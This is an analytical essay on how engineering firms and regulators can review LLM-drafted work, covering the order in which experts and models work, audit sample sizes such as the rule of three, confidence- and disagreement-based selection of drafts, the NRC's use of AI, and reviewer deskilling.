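*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar concern among practitioners. Six employees at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, assessed reports GPT-5.4 had written on why overnight software tests failed. They warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after people had put the report aside. If the model calls something normal, one said, "you might not even think about looking there". This fits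 Siddique's account, but the employees raised the concern in a focus group on diagnosing failures, and nobody counted what they overlooked.

### Four orders of work

Siddique argues that the order in which the expert and the model work matters more than how good the model is, and compares four arrangements:

- **Model first:** the model writes the list, and the expert checks it and adds to it.
- **Independent, then merged:** experts and the model work without seeing each other's lists, and a lead analyst combines them.
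- **Expert first:** the expert finishes a list alone and then asks the model for gaps.
- **Clerical help only:** the expert does all the safety reasoning, and the model handles formatting and cross-references.

Suppose a vessel can burst in 20 ways. Siddique assumes that an expert working alone finds 85 percent of hazards and a model finds 65 percent, so the expert would find 17 of these and the model 13. If the model goes first, the expert has to look for the seven it missed. An expert who is still as good at finding hazards would find 85 percent of those, or about six. That brings the total to about 19, more than either would find alone.

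The competence shadow reduces that ability. Siddique assumes that the draft's categories leave 80 percent of the possibilities within reach, that 30 percent of the effort goes into searching, that the reviewer keeps 70 percent of the new hazards they think of, and that managers allow 60 percent of the usual time. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10 percent. In general, if m is the model's coverage, e is the expert's and k is the share of their ability that the expert keeps:

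coverage with the model first = m + (1 − m) × k × e

The expert now finds only 0.6 of the seven missing hazards on average. The final list has 13.6 of the 20, fewer than the expert would have found alone.

If the expert goes first, the model looks for the three hazards that the expert missed. Siddique assumes that seeing the expert's list reduces the model's own ability by 30 percent, and that the expert accepts 70 percent of its valid suggestions:

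coverage with the expert first = e + (1 − e) × 0.7 × 0.7 × m

This adds about one hazard to the expert's 17.

For independent work, Siddique assumes that everyone overlooks 12 percent of hazards because they share some blind spots. The rest of the formula covers hazards that n experts and the model all happen to miss separately:

coverage with independent work = 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − e)ⁿ × (1 − m)

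| Order of work | Coverage | Hazards found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 85% | 17.0 |
| Model first | 68% | 13.6 |
| Clerical help only | 84% | 16.7 |
| Independent, then merged (three experts) | 88% | 17.6 |
| Expert first | 90% | 18.0 |

Clerical help scores slightly below unaided work because the tasks given to the model may include some safety reasoning. Siddique estimates that the model saves 30 percent of the time spent on those tasks.

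### How well the argument holds up

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering, but says the general conclusions hold for a wide range of them. Some of the conclusions hold only for a narrower range.

The comparison between model first and expert first is uneven because only the model-first calculation includes time pressure, though an expert who works first could face the same deadline. In Siddique's approach, an expert with 60 percent of the usual time finds 60 percent as many hazards, or 51 percent of the total instead of 85 percent. Adding the model's suggestions raises this to 67 percent, slightly below the 68 percent for model first.

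That approach probably exaggerates the harm from time pressure, since people tend to find the most obvious hazards early. Under the search formula that Lijo uses for checking drafts, an expert who finds 85 percent of the hazards in the full time would find 68 percent in 60 percent of that time. The last row of the table applies this formula to both orders of work.

| Assumption | Model first | Expert first |
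|---|---|---|
| Siddique's calculation | 68% | 90% |
| Full time for both | 70% | 90% |
| 60 percent of the time for both | 68% | 67% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 71% | 78% |

Having the expert work first therefore looks better if experts have enough time, and probably also if they don't. But it can't save time on the analysis itself, because the expert does all of it and then also reads the model's suggestions. Under a fixed deadline, starting with the model's draft may be better than having the expert work alone. By Siddique's figures, a rushed expert would find 51 percent of hazards alone and 68 percent with the draft. The 17-point loss from starting with the draft comes from comparing a rushed reviewer with an unhurried expert.

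The case for independent work has a different weakness, because its 88 percent depends on having three experts. The formula gives 87.8 percent for three experts without the model and 87.9 percent with it. For one expert with the model, it gives 84 percent, less than the 85 percent for the expert alone. Merging a second list into the first can't remove hazards, so this drop must come from the formula, which allows for shared blind spots in the merged list but not in the lone expert's figure. The example mostly shows that extra experts are useful, though they also take extra time.

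Siddique also calculates how good a model must be for the model-first order to match an expert working alone:

m ≥ e × (1 − k) ÷ (1 − k × e)

The paper reports an answer of 74 percent, but the formula gives 84 percent with the paper's own values. If reviewers really keep only a tenth of their ability to find missing hazards, the model has to be almost as good as the expert.

The argument therefore depends mainly on how much of that ability reviewers keep. If the model finds 65 percent of the hazards, the model-first order finds as many as the expert alone when reviewers keep about 67 percent of it. Siddique's 10 percent is far below this, but it is the product of four guesses, and making a few of them more favourable would change the conclusion.

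A firm could measure how much of their ability to find hazards engineers keep when they review a draft. It could delete some entries from a trusted hazard analysis and ask one group of engineers to review the rest as if it were a model's draft. Another group would analyse the same system from scratch in the same time. If the unaided engineers found 85 percent of the deleted hazards and the reviewers found 60 percent, the reviewers would have kept about 70 percent of their ability. With a model's draft that covered 65 percent of the hazards, total coverage after review would then be 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.60, or 86 percent, about the same as for the expert alone.

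### What a model can add

A model may also list hazards that people overlook. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA with ChatGPT to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. It concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention, but that with careful design it might outperform human experts. If that was possible with a 2023 model, Siddique's assumption that a model finds fewer hazards than an expert may already be wrong for some systems. An expert who found only 60 percent of the hazards alone would end up with more by starting from a draft that contained 65 percent, even with the full competence shadow.

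Siddique cites a study by Collier and colleagues that found models adequate at the creative part of identifying hazards but weak at risk assessments that depend on numbers. An engineer could therefore accept a model's suggestion that fire might heat the vessel but ignore its estimate of how often that happens. Several of the papers that Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed use models to look for reasons to doubt a safety claim. According to Nuclear News, the Department of Energy's spokesperson credited Gordian, the licensing tool from the March demonstration, with finding gaps and inconsistencies that several rounds of human review might miss.

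This may help some readers more than others. The Westermo employees saw little value in reports on simple or familiar failures, but thought the reports could help less experienced colleagues or anyone facing an unfamiliar failure. They particularly liked the section pointing to relevant log entries, because it let them look at the evidence before deciding whether to accept the model's explanation.

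A model can find new hazards and still distract the reviewer from others, so evidence that it finds new ones doesn't refute Siddique. The expert-first order has the practical advantage that the expert can use the model's additions without having seen its list beforehand. The additions still take time to check, which Siddique's formulas leave out. If the model suggests 40 ways the vessel could burst, and all but one are invalid or already on the engineer's list, checking them at three minutes each takes two hours to find one new hazard. That time is well spent if missing the hazard would have led to an undersized valve.

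Merging two full lists would take longer, because someone has to recognise when differently worded entries describe the same hazard. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared lists by their labels and reported complete disagreement when two models had used different names for the same controllers. Its replacement counts shared words, but for most kinds of entry its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than when entries were compared by meaning. A firm that merged its lists by counting shared words would have many duplicates to remove, and might mistake them for new hazards.

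### The nuclear regulator's own reviews

Regulators have to look for omissions in other people's documents. An application to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, may be accurate throughout but omit an accident that the plant should be able to withstand. Siddique points out that a hazard analysis that experts thought through can look identical to one for which they only edited a model's draft. A regulator who sees only the finished document can't tell how it was produced.

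An NRC official credits AI with shortening its reviews. The agency has finished several early, as NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* records:

| Review | Planned | Actual | Below estimated resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 months | 18 months | 11% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 months | 10 months | 43% |
| NuScale US460 | 24 months | 22 months | 8% |

These figures don't show what AI contributed. The NRC attributes the faster Hermes 2 review to reusing environmental information from its review of Hermes 1, a similar reactor. It approved Hermes 2 in November 2024, nine months before it launched SimplifAI, its internal chatbot. Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) attributes the faster pace to a 2024 law, executive orders and new licensing rules, and does not mention AI.

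The NRC gives figures for some of its other reforms. It expects a general environmental study for new reactors to save up to 40 percent of staff effort per application, or roughly 6,000 hours. Its entry on AI describes a trial of the internal tool on an application for an enrichment plant, and the use of Microsoft's Copilot to research precedents and compare documents, but gives no figure for hours saved.

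Most of the NRC's uses of AI were still pilots in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The agency's chatbot, SimplifAI, runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions from NRC documents. The NRC expects the chatbot to make its decisions more timely, and says that AI does not replace professional judgement (*How We Are Using AI*).

The agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, has since said that success should mean inspectors spend less time on administration and technical reviewers find relevant information faster, without any loss of quality or independence (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). The NRC could measure both time savings, but finding information faster is different from noticing that some is missing. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for the passages on loss of cooling will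 get the scenarios the applicant included, but still has to think of the ones the applicant left out.

Estimates from outside the agency put the savings higher. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, describes a project funded by the Department of Energy in which AI agents would handle routine exchanges between the applicant and the NRC. The project team estimates that this would shorten reviews by 65 percent and save up to 77 percent of the labour. After analysing more than 1,200 documents from advanced-reactor applications, the team classified 95 percent of the interactions as free of issues that would block approval. The savings would be safe only if the agents could reliably recognise the other 5 percent, and missing information might well be among the hardest issues to detect.

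Microsoft estimated that its software could save 25 to 75 percent of the cost of compiling new permitting documents, according to *AI For Permitting*, slides that Lacich presented at an NRC workshop. Microsoft sells the software, and its estimate covers writing applications, not reviewing them. In the same slides, Idaho National Laboratory recommended having experts ask questions like a regulator's and measuring the error rates of AI tools.

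The NRC has not published error rates for its AI-assisted reviews or the staff hours that AI has saved in them. It could measure both by having two teams review several chapters of an application, alternating which team uses AI, and comparing the hours they spend and the omissions they find. Ideally, it would first remove a few required items from the chapters.

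## Deciding when less checking is enough

In the running example, engineers spend 75 minutes checking each relief-valve draft, although 80 in 100 contain no consequential error. As models improve, the firm will want to decide when it can check some drafts less, or not at all. To do so, it needs to know the highest error rate it can tolerate in unchecked drafts and have evidence that its drafts stay below that rate.

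Professional rules may already determine whether less checking is allowed. An engineer who must be in responsible charge of a report can't seal it without reading it, however good the model is. So for signed work, checking less will usually mean a shorter check, or a full check of only some parts. The calculations below also work for one part of a report, such as its table of input values.

### The tolerable error rate

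In Lijo's search model, checking isn't worth starting when the share of faulty drafts is below

tolerable error rate = search time ÷ (cost of an escaped error − time per correction)

The firm's engineers need 47 minutes on average to find an error and 50 to correct it. The table gives the tolerable rate of consequential errors for several costs, and the number of audited drafts, all free of such errors, that would show the drafts meet that rate.

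| Cost of an escaped error | Tolerable error rate | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 4% | 75 |
| 78 hours | 1% | 300 |
| 500 hours | 0.16% | 1,900 |
| 1,020 hours | 0.08% | 3,900 |

The last row uses the average cost from the earlier example in which one escaped error in 100 bursts a vessel.

A firm that can only choose between the full 75-minute check and no check should use a higher threshold, because the whole check has to save more time than it takes. If each missed error loses the firm 78 hours, the full check is worthwhile when more than about 2 percent of drafts are faulty. When between 1 and 2 percent are faulty, a short check is better than a full check or none.

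A client may judge the error rate against unaided work instead of by cost. Engineers working unaided let an error through in 2 percent of reports. If the client refuses anything worse, the firm has to stay at or below 2 percent, even where the cost formula allows 4.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share q of the model's drafts contain a consequential error, and the firm audits n drafts chosen at random. If errors occur independently, the chance that none of the n drafts has a consequential error is (1 − q)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, 100 audited drafts would all be free of consequential errors 37 percent of the time, so that result is weak evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent.

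To claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of drafts are wrong, the firm needs a sample so large that a clean result would be unlikely if the claim were false. The usual standard is a chance of at most 5 percent:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q). The logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small, so

n ≈ 3 ÷ q

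For an error rate of 1 percent, the approximation gives 300 drafts and the exact formula 299. The rule also works in reverse. If audits of n drafts find no errors, the estimated upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons might otherwise think a procedure safe when they had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

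Good drafts can easily fail this audit. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, the chance that all 299 audits are clean is only about 22 percent. Even at 0.1 percent, it is about 74 percent. Auditing 300 drafts at 75 minutes each would also take 375 hours, and a firm that writes 200 reports a year would need 18 months to collect them, by which time it would probably have changed models.

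Drafts that resemble each other provide less evidence than the formula assumes. In Lijo's experiment with company briefs, the drafting model made no errors in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1 percent if the briefs are independent. But Lijo calls 140 a generous count, because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings. Three hundred relief-valve drafts for ten vessels would likewise provide less evidence than 300 independent drafts.

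#### What one error does

A single error is enough to defeat the 1 percent claim.

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate after 300 audits | Audits needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 299 |
| One | 1.6% | 473 |
| Two | 2.1% | 628 |

The firm has to choose the number of audits, and how many errors it will allow, before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 audits, finds one error and decides to continue to 473. If it can extend the audit this way, drafts with a true error rate of 1 percent would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. The firm also can't discount the error because someone has since fixed the prompt. The new prompt may well be better, but the firm hasn't audited any of its drafts yet.

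### Keeping the audit separate from the review

The firm's existing records of ordinary reviews are weaker evidence than audits, because an engineer who finds nothing in a draft may have missed an error. If engineers find 80 percent of errors, the firm can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.2 percent after 299 drafts in which they found nothing. If they find 35 percent, which was the highest share of doctors who caught any one error in the patient-message simulation, the limit is about 2.8 percent.

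The records can also be misleading, because an engineer who believes the drafts are good checks them less and finds fewer errors, which then seems to confirm the belief.

The auditor should therefore be a different engineer, who sees the draft as the model wrote it and doesn't know what the reviewer changed. Ideally the auditor works out the valve size from the plant's documents before opening the draft. Auditors miss errors too, so the firm should plant some to measure how many they catch. If an auditor catches 80 percent of the planted errors, the firm needs 373 clean audits instead of 299.

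Using another model as the auditor saves less work than it seems to, because people still have to measure how often that model is wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge each other's answers to exam-style questions and calculated how many human checks it would take to correct for each judge's mistakes. Of 56 pairings of a judge with a model, only six needed fewer human checks than an ordinary random audit of the same precision, and none did on questions that included images.

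### A real audit with two misses in 53

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed research on improving model-written code and published an unusually detailed audit of the AI help used in the review. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts of 6,942 records for possible relevance. The serious mistake at this stage is excluding a relevant paper, because nobody reads it afterwards.

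A second coder, an engineer who was not an author and didn't know the model's decisions, recoded a random sample of 322 records. The coder's decisions matched the model's on 91.4 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.78. The model had excluded two of the 53 records the coder considered relevant, a false-exclusion rate of 3.8 percent.

Two misses in 53 give a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 13.0 percent for the true miss rate. If the true rate were 13.0 percent, two or fewer misses would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 0.5 percent, two or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The model might therefore miss anywhere from about five to about 130 of every 1,000 relevant papers.

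The interval is wide because only 53 of the 322 recoded records were relevant and so could have been wrongly excluded. Even with no misses, the upper limit would have been 5.5 percent. To show a rate below 1 percent, the coder would have needed about 300 relevant records, which would have meant recoding about 1,800 records at the same proportion.

The 3.8 percent figure is also correct only if the coder was right. Kadam and the coder discussed their disagreements, and Kadam overturned none of the model's decisions at this stage, so both records stayed out of the review. The records may have been irrelevant. Whoever plans an audit should choose in advance who will settle such disagreements, preferably a third person who doesn't know which answer was the model's.

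The audit of a later stage shows why blind coding matters. The model had also recorded whether each technique improved or worsened the code, and the second coder disagreed with 20.9 percent of these judgements. Kadam reviewed all 920 rows of extracted data and corrected four, but none of the corrections concerned these judgements. Some of the coder's disagreements were surely matters of opinion, but a gap this large suggests that reading a model's answer is a poor substitute for working one out independently.

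Kadam then calculated how much the conclusions could change if the model were wrong as often as the coder disagreed with it. In the model's data, 76 percent of techniques were reported to improve their target. At that error rate, the share could be from 55 to 82 percent. A reader can still conclude that most techniques were reported to improve their target, but can't rely on the exact share.

### Choosing drafts by consequence

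If the firm can't justify less checking for every draft, it may still be able to justify it for some. The simplest method is to sort drafts by how much harm an error could do. A draft for a toxic gas vessel would get a full review, and a draft for a small cold-water vessel would get a shorter one. Each class of draft has its own tolerable error rate and needs its own audit.

The level of review doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a dangerous vessel gets a full review even when several models confidently agree on the wrong valve size. The same error in a low-consequence report is likely to be missed. An error can also put a report in the wrong class. If two models take the vessel's contents from the same outdated document, both may describe a toxic gas as nitrogen, and the report would then get the shorter check. The firm should therefore take the class from the plant's current equipment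 register, not from the draft.

### Choosing drafts by the model's confidence

A firm could instead have the model rate its confidence in each draft, and have experts review the drafts with low ratings. Choi and colleagues found that models were usually right more often when they reported higher confidence, but most were also overconfident. On questions with images, all eight models were overconfident, by 10 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and almost 60 for the worst.

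Software can also estimate confidence from outside the model. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested one such method, which sorts answers into tiers. Of the 571 answers in the tier marked reliable, 27 (4.7 percent) were wrong. That would be too many for a firm that tolerates an error rate of only 1 percent. People still had to review 78 to 79 percent of the answers to reach 95 percent accuracy overall.

Another signal is whether a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered a set of hard science questions 50 times each. On 77 percent of the questions, at least 80 percent of its answers agreed, yet the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but a model that misunderstands a question can still repeat the same mistake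 50 times, and this method would then mark the draft as safe.

#### Adding spot checks

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require accurate confidence scores. An expert reviews every item below a confidence threshold and a few randomly chosen items above it. The threshold moves whenever the expert finds an error.

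Suppose the firm wants at most 10 percent of all errors to go unreviewed, and spot-checks 5 percent of the high-confidence drafts. An error found in a draft below the confidence threshold lowers the threshold by 0.1 steps, because the ordinary review is working. An error found in a spot check raises it by (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05, or 17 steps, because it represents about 20 errors in high-confidence drafts, most of which nobody reviewed.

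Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that go unreviewed will end up close to the target, even if the confidence scores are worthless. Bad scores only make the method send more drafts to the expert. The proof allows a margin of

(1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ spot-check rate) ÷ number of errors

With a step size of 0.05 and a spot-check rate of 5 percent, the margin is 40 divided by the number of errors. Reducing it to 10 percentage points takes 400 errors, or 40,000 drafts if 1 percent are faulty. The method therefore suits an organisation that processes very large numbers of similar items better than it suits the relief-valve firm. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all drafts, which works better when errors are rare.

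Both versions assume that the expert catches every error in a reviewed draft. If the firm's engineers catch 80 percent of the errors in the drafts they review, 10 percent of all errors are missed because nobody reviews the drafts containing them, and another 18 percent are missed despite review.

### Choosing drafts by disagreement between models

The firm could also give the same task to several models and have engineers look at the cases where the answers differ. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this in a project to label what tutors do in mathematics lessons. Six models labelled 6,595 remarks using a codebook, a set of written definitions for the labels. Two experts then gave input on the remarks the models labelled differently, and a model used that input to improve the codebook.

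| Codebook used by the models | Average time per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's proposed revisions | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 179 minutes | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | About 300 hours on the wider project | 57.8% |

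In a study of two experts on one project, about three hours of work on well-chosen cases improved accuracy more than six months of ordinary revision. Editing the model's proposals hardly improved accuracy. The experts who did best also had to decide each case themselves without seeing any model's answer, which may also have contributed to the gain. Both experts had already spent those six months learning the material, so new experts might need longer.

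In a separate check on 825 remarks, labels were less accurate when models disagreed more. This supports using disagreement to find difficult cases, but it doesn't justify ignoring the cases where models agree. Even on the labels with the least disagreement, the best codebook scored only 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

#### How much disagreement reveals

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how many errors this method can expose when two models judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

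both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

share of errors exposed = 1 − (both wrong ÷ the smaller error rate)

The second formula gives the share of the more accurate model's errors on which the other model disagrees. For error rates of 10 and 5 percent:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
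| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5.0% | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues found the two middle correlations in the table for 15 open-weight models, using readings of the models' internal activity. The average was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Choosing a different family helped less than one might expect from the table. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9 percent of false claims when the models came from different families and 9.8 percent when they came from the same family. Choosing an accurate second model mattered more than choosing an unrelated one, because error rates varied so much between models.

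Leading models may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimated that the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Combining leading models with weaker ones gave more independent evidence, but the weaker ones would presumably raise more false alarms.

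How a firm uses disagreement between models also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so if people reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, wrong answers would go unreviewed on at most 1.6 percent. But people would also have to review many questions that the majority had answered correctly.

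*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that all the models agree on the same wrong answer. No rule that uses only agreement can detect these errors, but contradictory answers can reveal some of them. The firm could ask two models whether the valve is large enough and, in a separate session, whether it is too small. If both models answer yes both times, they share an error, which the firm can detect without knowing the right size. But if both consistently answer that an undersized valve is large enough, this check will miss the error.

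### Random samples

A random sample of drafts is as likely to include errors that several models make confidently as any other errors, because the selection doesn't depend on the models' output. But reviewing the sample will miss most errors of every kind. If experts review 10 percent of drafts and catch 80 percent of the errors in them, they find only 8 percent of all errors. Random sampling is mainly useful for measuring how many errors the other methods miss.

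The audit sample has to include drafts that looked safe. Suppose the model marks 900 of 1,000 drafts as high confidence and 100 as low. Auditors check 60 from each group and find one error in the high-confidence sample and 12 in the low-confidence sample. Adding the samples together gives 13 errors in 120 drafts, or 10.8 percent. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's size, as Choi and colleagues recommend, gives 3.5 percent, or about 35 errors in the 1,000 drafts. About 15 of those are estimated to be in the high-confidence group, and an audit of only the low-confidence group would miss them.

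Accuracy estimates based on a sample of checked answers are often too rough to support a strict limit on the error rate. When Choi and colleagues used 200 checked answers to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy, the typical error was about 2.5 percentage points when they sampled groups in proportion to their size and 4.6 points when they sampled the same number from each group. That is precise enough to compare two models, but not to show that fewer than 1 percent of drafts are wrong.

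Medical laboratories have long used software rules to release routine test results without a person checking them. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a trial in which 4,540 results passed the rules. Two senior technologists checked a random 151 of these and found no errors. By the rule of three, the share of wrongly released results could still have been as high as 2 percent. The laboratory then released 43,224 results this way over about three months, and at 2 percent, about 850 of them would have been wrong. The laboratory may have had other reasons for confidence, since people had written the rules and could inspect them, which is much harder to do with a language model.

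### "Reliable on these tasks"

Even a random sample misleads if the firm uses the same results to pick out the kinds of report the model does well and to prove that it does them well. Suppose the firm audits 15 drafts of each of 20 kinds of relief-valve report, and the true error rate is 5 percent for every kind. By chance, about nine kinds will show no errors in the audit. The firm might call those nine reliable because 135 clean audits would normally put the error rate below 2.2 percent, but their true error rate is still 5 percent.

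Lijo gives a similar example in which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task. Each task gets ten attempts and counts as reliable if at least nine succeed. About 38 percent of the tasks qualify, and their measured success rate is 93 percent. Evaluators can avoid this overestimate by choosing the tasks using half of the results and measuring reliability on the other half, or by defining the kinds of report before looking at any results. When a vendor describes a model as reliable on certain tasks, a buyer should ask whether the vendor chose those tasks before or after testing.

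### When to restore full review

Audit results apply only to the process that produced the audited drafts. A new model version can make fewer errors but worse ones. Kadam cites an analysis by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, in which a newer model passed more tests than its predecessor but its bugs were more severe. A safeguard can also work less well on new kinds of cases. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find errors that two models shared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar data and 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

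Firms therefore have to record which model and prompt produced each audited draft. The students who produced the data for Ding's study did not log the exact model versions, so Ding had to repeat part of the work with a date-stamped version to see whether the pattern held.

Croatian laboratory medicine has a sensible precedent. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* tells laboratories to set all their criteria before they begin testing an automatic release system, to keep results from going out during the test, and to check each result against every rule, stopping automatic release if any criterion isn't met. The relief-valve firm could likewise decide in advance what should trigger a return to full review:

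- The supplier updates the model, or the firm changes the prompt, the software or the source documents.
- A report involves a fluid, type of vessel or emergency that the audit didn't cover. Only reports of that kind need to return to full review.
- Anyone finds a consequential error in a report that had a reduced check.
- The share of drafts with low confidence or disagreement changes sharply.
- Staff fall behind on spot checks, or auditors start missing planted errors.

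After an error, the firm should also recheck earlier reports from the same process, because they may contain the same mistake. It can reduce checking again once it has done a new set of audits and found no errors.

Spot checks can be slow to find a faulty draft. If the firm fully reviews 10 percent of drafts and reviewers detect 80 percent of the faulty ones they see, it catches one faulty draft in 12.5. On average, 11 or 12 faulty drafts will go out before a spot check catches one, whatever the error rate. If the firm reviews half of the drafts, one or two will go out. Where a single missed error could burst a vessel, a small spot check does not give adequate warning.

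### The case for reviewing everything

The strongest reason to keep reviewing every draft is that firms can rarely collect enough evidence to justify stopping. If an escaped relief-valve error loses a firm 1,020 hours on average, the firm needs about 3,900 clean audits before it can stop, which is almost 20 years of reports at 200 a year. Reviewing every draft also doesn't require predicting which ones are wrong, so a person at least sees the drafts with confident shared errors.

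The argument against checking everything is that people can't keep up careful checking indefinitely. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, a paper on laboratory testing, argues that staff who have to judge large numbers of reports quickly will inevitably tire and make mistakes. Human review can also be impractical when there are too many reports. The hospital software in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* generates about 80,000 reports automatically every day. Once review becomes a formality, a signature misleads the client about how carefully the report was checked.

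A hurried review of every draft can catch more errors than a careful review of a few. Suppose the firm has 1,000 minutes to check 100 drafts. At 10 minutes each, the search formula predicts that engineers will find 19 percent of the errors. If they gave 13 randomly chosen drafts the full 75 minutes, they would find about 10 percent. The careful review does better only if the firm can choose 13 drafts that contain more than about a quarter of the errors.

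The formula probably makes the hurried review look better than it is, because an engineer with 10 minutes may never open the data sheet and so would miss an out-of-date flow rate. The firm can test this by planting errors in drafts and counting how many its engineers catch. If they catch few, it should give them more time or fewer drafts to check.

The firm should keep reviewing every draft relief-valve report but needn't check every part equally. If a few hundred audits show that software copies values from the plant's database correctly, engineers can stop comparing those values by hand.

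## What the reviewing expert needs

Having an engineer review every relief-valve draft protects the plant only if the engineer understands the calculation, has time to check it and is free to reject the draft. These conditions depend largely on the firm, because reviewers rarely control their own training, the number of drafts they get or what happens when they reject one.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

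Some checks are much easier than the work itself. An engineer can compare a flow rate with its data sheet in seconds, and Lean can confirm a proof that took mathematicians years to find. In both cases the checker has something reliable to compare the draft with. But no data sheet lists every emergency a vessel might face, so to judge whether the report has left one out, the engineer has to go through much the same reasoning as someone writing it.

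It is also harder to know when to stop checking than when to stop writing. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, reports an argument by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, that writers generally know when a document is good enough, but checkers don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Wilkins concludes that checking cancels out AI's productivity gains. That goes well beyond Feigh's argument, and the Northwestern radiologists finished their reports faster when they started from drafts.

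Bara (2026) describes a "validation paradox" in *HAIF*, a proposed set of working rules for teams that use AI. Organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, but need the same skills to check its output.

The problem gets worse when a draft goes beyond what the reviewer could have produced. Suppose the model predicts that the vessel will release a mixture of liquid and vapour, and sizes the valve with a specialised method the engineer has never used. The engineer can confirm the pressure and redo the arithmetic, but can't tell whether the method suits this vessel. Replacing it with a familiar method could make the report worse. When physics specialists disagreed with GPT-6 Astra about their own research problems, Astra was right in every case.

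Someone has to be able to justify each step that affects the valve size, but a reviewer doesn't have to be able to write a better draft than the model. The firm could ask a specialist to check the unfamiliar part, or it could compare the result with a test case with a known answer. If neither is possible, the engineer shouldn't sign the report.

### Losing practice

Reviewers may also lose their skills. Bara argues that senior staff are good at catching AI errors at first, but that their detection rate falls unnoticed over months of reduced practice. Bara presents no new data, and other evidence is limited.

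*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4 percent. If the relief-valve engineers' detection rate fell by the same proportion, from 80 to 63 percent, the errors they missed would rise from 4 to about 7 per 100 reports.

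The doctors may have lost some skill, but the study compared two periods, and their patients or workload could have changed between them. The AI also marked images instead of writing text, and spotting a growth on a screen is quite different from checking a calculation.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent. The experiment covered one short task, so it can't show what happens over a career, but it suggests that a junior engineer who only ever edits drafts may never learn enough to review them well.

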